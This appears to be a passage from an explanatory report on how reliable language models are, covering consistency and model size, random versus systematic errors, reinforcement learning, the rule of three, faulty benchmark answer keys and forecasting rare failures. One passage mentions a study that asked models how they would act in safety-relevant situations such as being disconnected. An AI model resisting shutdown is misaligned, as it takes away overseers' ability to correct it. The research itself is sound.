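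A model that repeatedly fails the same task also scores well on outcome consistency, which helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The apparent effect of size depends on how often the smaller models already succeed. On GSM8K, even the smallest Qwen3 model solved 63 per cent of the original problems, and larger models were steadily more consistent. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings but not others was 41 per cent for the smallest model, 47 per cent at 4 billion parameters and 26 per cent for the largest. Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested still had success rates low enough that improvement makes their results more mixed.

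A fairer comparison includes only questions that a model first answered correctly, and measures how often its most common result across wordings was not correct. By this measure, the larger Qwen3 model is clearly steadier. Without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate was less than half that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on all four question sets. The rate fell from 7.9 to 3.2 per cent on GSM8K, from 34 to 11 per cent on TruthfulQA, and from 73 to 33 per cent on SimpleQA, although the smaller model had only 11 correct answers on SimpleQA.

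The choice of model family also matters. GPT-4.1-mini had a lower mismatch rate than the full GPT-4.1 on three of the four sets. On SimpleQA this was because the smaller model was wrong about 80 per cent of the time, but on the mathematics sets it was also slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1. Consistency therefore seems more closely related to a model's accuracy on the task than to its size.

The Princeton comparison also puts large models at a disadvantage because many of them are reasoning models, which could not run at temperature zero. The two studies used different tasks as well, and an agent that searches the web can take many more routes than a model answering one question. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. The Princeton finding applies only to consistency, and larger models had better overall reliability scores on average.

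### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They split a model's error into *bias*, the part that remains in its average answer, and *variance*, the part that comes from individual answers differing from that average:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its errors are nearly all random.

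For example, in their coding test, SWE-bench, an agent repairs a fault in real software, and unit tests check the result. If a particular test passes in a share p of runs, the average error on it is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Over many tests, error-incoherence is therefore the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of (1 − p). This is the chance that a test that failed in one run will pass in another. Model A would score 0.95 and Model B 0.

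The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They used science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would act in situations relevant to safety, such as being disconnected.

In every setting, errors were more random on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On science questions and SWE-bench, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

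This does not prove that long reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason longer on the attempts where it is least certain. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations build up over a long run unless something corrects them, but they did not test this. When they used the models' settings to ask for more reasoning on science questions, accuracy rose and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the answer needs checking, even though asking for more reasoning generally helps.

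The effect of model size on how random the errors were depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so the remaining errors tended to become more random, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

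An artificial task gave a similar result. Small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers ended closer to that point, but as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the transformers learned where to go sooner than how to follow a long path accurately.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex work, its failures are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But errors can also become more random as models improve, just as outcome consistency can fall. If a model never solves a problem and its successor solves it half the time, error-incoherence on a pass-or-fail test rises from 0 to 0.5. Across a whole set of problems, it falls again once the model solves most of them every time and always fails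 the rest.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have reached that stage on easy questions, since another attempt would correct only about 4 per cent of its failures on Humanity's First Exam. Hägele and colleagues tested much older models, so their results on the hardest questions may not hold for today's models.

Which remedy can work also depends on how much of the error is bias and how much is variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Voting doesn't reduce bias either, and neither method suits an agent that can't undo its actions.

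### What reinforcement learning changes

Reducing bias requires changing the model or the information and tools it has. One common method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

A simplified calculation shows why this training turns occasional success into frequent success. Suppose a single adjustable number, z, sets the chance of a right answer, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is p, and it rises with z at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 1 or 99 per cent of the time. Training therefore has its strongest effect on problems that the model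 solves on some attempts and fails on others. It has little effect on problems that the model almost never solves, because there are few successes to reinforce, or on problems that it almost always solves, because few failures remain.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were more accurate on single attempts, but when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved more problems at least once. In one test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the original version was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts per problem.

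Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind them. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 out of 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The researchers conclude that training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

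Training can make a model much more reliable even if it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises this to 90 per cent on eight of them but cuts it to zero on the other two. The average success rate rises from 30 to 72 per cent. Pass^5, the chance that five attempts are all correct, rises from 0.2 to 47 per cent, while pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct, falls from nearly 100 to 80 per cent. The training greatly helps a user who needs the first answer to be right, but someone who can run many attempts and check them perfectly can no longer get two of the problems solved.

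Researchers disagree about whether training can take a model beyond what it could originally do. As its title states, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, such as from easy to hard. In principle, a model that has learned the easier problems may occasionally start to solve harder ones, which would give training more successes to reinforce. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time. They also found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

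Rounding differences can also disrupt this training, because one program generates the attempts and another adjusts the model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the two programs calculated slightly different probabilities and the researchers didn't correct for the difference. Training went smoothly when they added a statistical correction or made the two programs' probabilities match exactly.

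Developers could also train models directly for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that calibration and safety have improved faster than consistency because developers have deliberately trained for them. But rewarding a model for giving the same answer every time would also reinforce repeated mistakes.

A safer reward would require the model to be right on every one of several attempts, or on several wordings of the same problem. In the simplified model, the chance that ten attempts all succeed is p^10, which rises with z at a rate of 10p^10(1 − p). An ordinary reward has 25 times as much effect on a problem with a 50 per cent success rate as on one with 99 per cent, whereas the ten-attempt reward has more than 18 times as much effect on the problem at 99 per cent. Such training would mainly make good performance more dependable. It would do almost nothing for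 problems the model rarely solves, so it would make most sense after ordinary training.

Rewarding correct results can improve consistency even when consistency is not the target. When ThinkingBox trained Qwen3.8-27B this way, the model's outcome consistency rose to 0.62. A model with the same overall success rates but an equal chance of succeeding at every task would have scored below 0.05 both before and after training, so the rise came from more tasks on which Qwen3.8-27B nearly always had the same result.

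## How many tests would it take to show very high reliability?

In practice, testing can show that a model fails less than once in a thousand tasks, but for most kinds of task it can't show that a model fails less than once in a million. To be 95 per cent confident that a model is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, a tester needs it to complete about 3,000 different tasks without a mistake. For 99.9999 per cent, the tester needs about three million. Most current benchmarks are far smaller, and in some, faulty questions and answers outnumber the best models' mistakes.

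### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only one time in 20, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a model's failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one mistake needs about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000 to support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability.

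A model that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. If it makes one mistake per 1,000 tasks on average, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a mistake. To have a 90 per cent chance, it must average only about one mistake per 28,000 tasks.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The tests counted in the rule must be independent tasks drawn at random from those the model will face. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes two sources of variation in a test score: randomness in the model's answers and the choice of tasks. Running the same tasks again reduces only the variation from randomness in the answers.

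Suppose a model always fails 1 per cent of tasks and always passes the rest. A tester who picks 30 tasks at random and runs each 100 times has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs. If the tester instead ran 3,000 different tasks once each, the chance of seeing no failures would be practically zero.

The formula for effective votes also estimates how many separate tasks a set of repeated attempts is worth. ThinkingBox-Bench ran each model twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, for 10,140 attempts per model. GPT-6 Astra's results imply a correlation of about 0.86 between two attempts at the same task, so its 10,140 attempts measure its success rate about as precisely as 590 attempts at separate tasks. Similarly, its 75 correct answers to 25 mechanics problems can rule out only a failure rate above about 11 per cent, whereas correct answers to 75 different problems could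 rule out one above 4 per cent.

The table shows what a perfect score on some existing tests would establish. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) gives the sizes of the three sets of mathematics problems. One of these sets, ASDiv, consists of school word problems.

| Test | Tasks | Failure rate would be below |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline tasks, without the faulty ones | 26 | 11% |
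| METR's 2026 tasks | 228 | 1.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.23% |
| ASDiv | 2,305 | 0.13% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.07% |

Only SimpleQA is large enough to support a claim of 99.9 per cent, and none of these tests could support 99.99 per cent. The main obstacle is finding millions of different tasks with known answers, since a provider already has the computing power to run millions of short attempts in parallel. Software can generate and mark any number of ten-digit multiplications, so very high reliability can be tested on them, but nobody can do the same for legal questions.

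### What engineers concluded about software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

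Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing enough. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first few fixes and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target reliability. The last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and fixing each one improves the program less. In tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an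 error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

Voting between separately written programs does not solve the problem either. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failure were one in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see one. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test too short to observe joint failures can't show that they are negligible, whether the voters are programs or language models.

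Butler and Finelli's argument leaves engineers with two unattractive choices. They can accept a less demanding requirement that tests can confirm, or stop trying to measure the failure rate by experiment and rely on other reasoning, such as formal proof. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that proof is practical only if designers plan for it, for example by limiting the number of interacting components. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining test results with other evidence supports stronger claims, but conclude that no existing method could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software.

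Ashmore is less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process them quickly in tests. If a system with the same reliability target handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. A language model that answers occasional questions is closer to this case than a flight computer is, but the tester still has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

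### Wrong answer keys hide the top of the scale

Suppose one model fails once in 100 tasks and another once in 10,000. On a test where 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, they would score about 94 and 95 per cent, so a hundredfold difference in reliability would appear as a gap of about one percentage point. Both models' remaining errors would also look like faults in the test.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of which researchers considered too easy for current models. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the benchmarks' wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for instance, began with ten cattle stalls and later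 referred to twenty.

This reduced 3,662 questions to 3,000, and more than half of those removed were about photographs. The method misses a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key, so some faults probably remain. The researchers removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions, and a later revision of the full test removed 110 of 1,319.

In eight of the 14 text benchmarks, at least three quarters of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. On GSM8K it fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the errors were real. On a test of what pronouns refer to, 90 per cent of the errors were real.

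The best model, OpenAI's o1 at high reasoning effort, made 13 mistakes on the 2,752 text questions (about 0.5 per cent), only three of them on the 1,236 mathematics questions. By the same method as the rule of three, three failures in 1,236 tasks support a failure rate below about 0.6 per cent, which is well short of showing 99.9 per cent reliability.

Some of the real errors followed patterns. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 per cent of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737, but then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake in 20 per cent of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A test with few problems of that kind could easily miss the fault, however many times the tester ran it.

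### Newer results on cleaned tests

Faulty tests can also make recent models look much weaker than they are. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six sets of physics problems. Only 19 were actual model errors. Another 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, and 95 from grading mistakes. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key contained √6P/18, an equal quantity.

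After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent on the expert-written physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 32.3 to 87.5 per cent on the research-level challenges of CritPt. The scores before and after correction cover different sets of questions. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so faulty questions it got credit for stayed in. The corrected scores on those four may therefore be somewhat too high.

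GPT-5.6-Sol still failed on 45 of the 462 questions kept, giving fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts at each. On one, it found the three correct numbers (48, 16 and 128) in every attempt but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. On others, it overlooked a special case that the question allowed or applied a valid result where its conditions did not hold.

Cleaning a test removes noise but also makes it smaller. CritPt shrank from 70 challenges to 54, so even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent.

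Benchmarks in other fields have similar faults. On a set of difficult image-recognition benchmarks, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42 to 48 per cent of the five best models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) reports that developers rarely revise answer keys after release and often copy the keys' mistakes into later benchmarks. Wrong keys also distort measurements of calibration, because a model that is confident and right appears overconfident when the key is wrong. Researchers at Princeton University found that nearly every agent's confidence predicted its results better after they removed τ-bench's faulty tasks.

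### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

A single pass or fail gives little information about a question that a model fails once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability of an unwanted response to each question. Their four-step method uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set.

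1. Find the probability p of the unwanted response to each question, either by sampling many answers or from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the points will lie close to a straight line.
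4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest probability among n questions.

For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 produces the response once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 attempts. The line predicts a rate of about one in 460 attempts for the riskiest question in 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

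The method needs far fewer questions than the rule of three, but it relies on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested it on at most 1,000 times as many questions as they started with, and they studied unwanted behaviour rather than mistakes in reasoning. If a model misreads one unusual kind of problem, its answers to other problems may show no sign of this, and the line would then not predict the failure.

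Repeated sampling can also reveal which questions a model fails occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) tested four small or older models on about 225 safety prompts. With three samples per prompt at temperature zero, 82 per cent of model-prompt pairs showed no failures. Broadwater then took 100 samples at temperature zero, 50 at one higher temperature and 20 at another. Many prompts that had seemed safe sometimes produced failures, and models with similar scores on the three-sample test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

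If a model fails on a prompt 2 per cent of the time, there is a 94 per cent chance that three samples will include no failures, and a 13 per cent chance that 100 samples will include none. For most prompts, Broadwater's estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples.

Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk, which is true of the number of prompts that ever cause a failure. But an average failure rate from three samples per prompt is not biased. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore use many different tasks to estimate the average failure rate, and repeat tasks to find the unstable ones.

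### Why a test result expires

A clean test is evidence about one model and one mix of questions. Suppose a model fails 0.1 per cent of arithmetic questions and 5 per cent of legal ones. If 1 per cent of its users' questions are legal, its overall failure rate is about 0.15 per cent. If that share grows to 20 per cent, the failure rate rises to about 1.1 per cent, although the model has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini say that the reliability of ordinary software can also differ greatly between users, and that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Jones and colleagues assume that future questions resemble those in the test.

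The unexplained drop in Opus 5's rejections of flawed engineering problems suggests that the model can also change without users knowing. An update meant to fix one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Broadwater suggests repeating the tests whenever a provider updates a model.

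Showing very high reliability may take longer than the model stays in use. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would need 300 days to complete three million without a mistake, and its provider would probably have updated or replaced the model by then.
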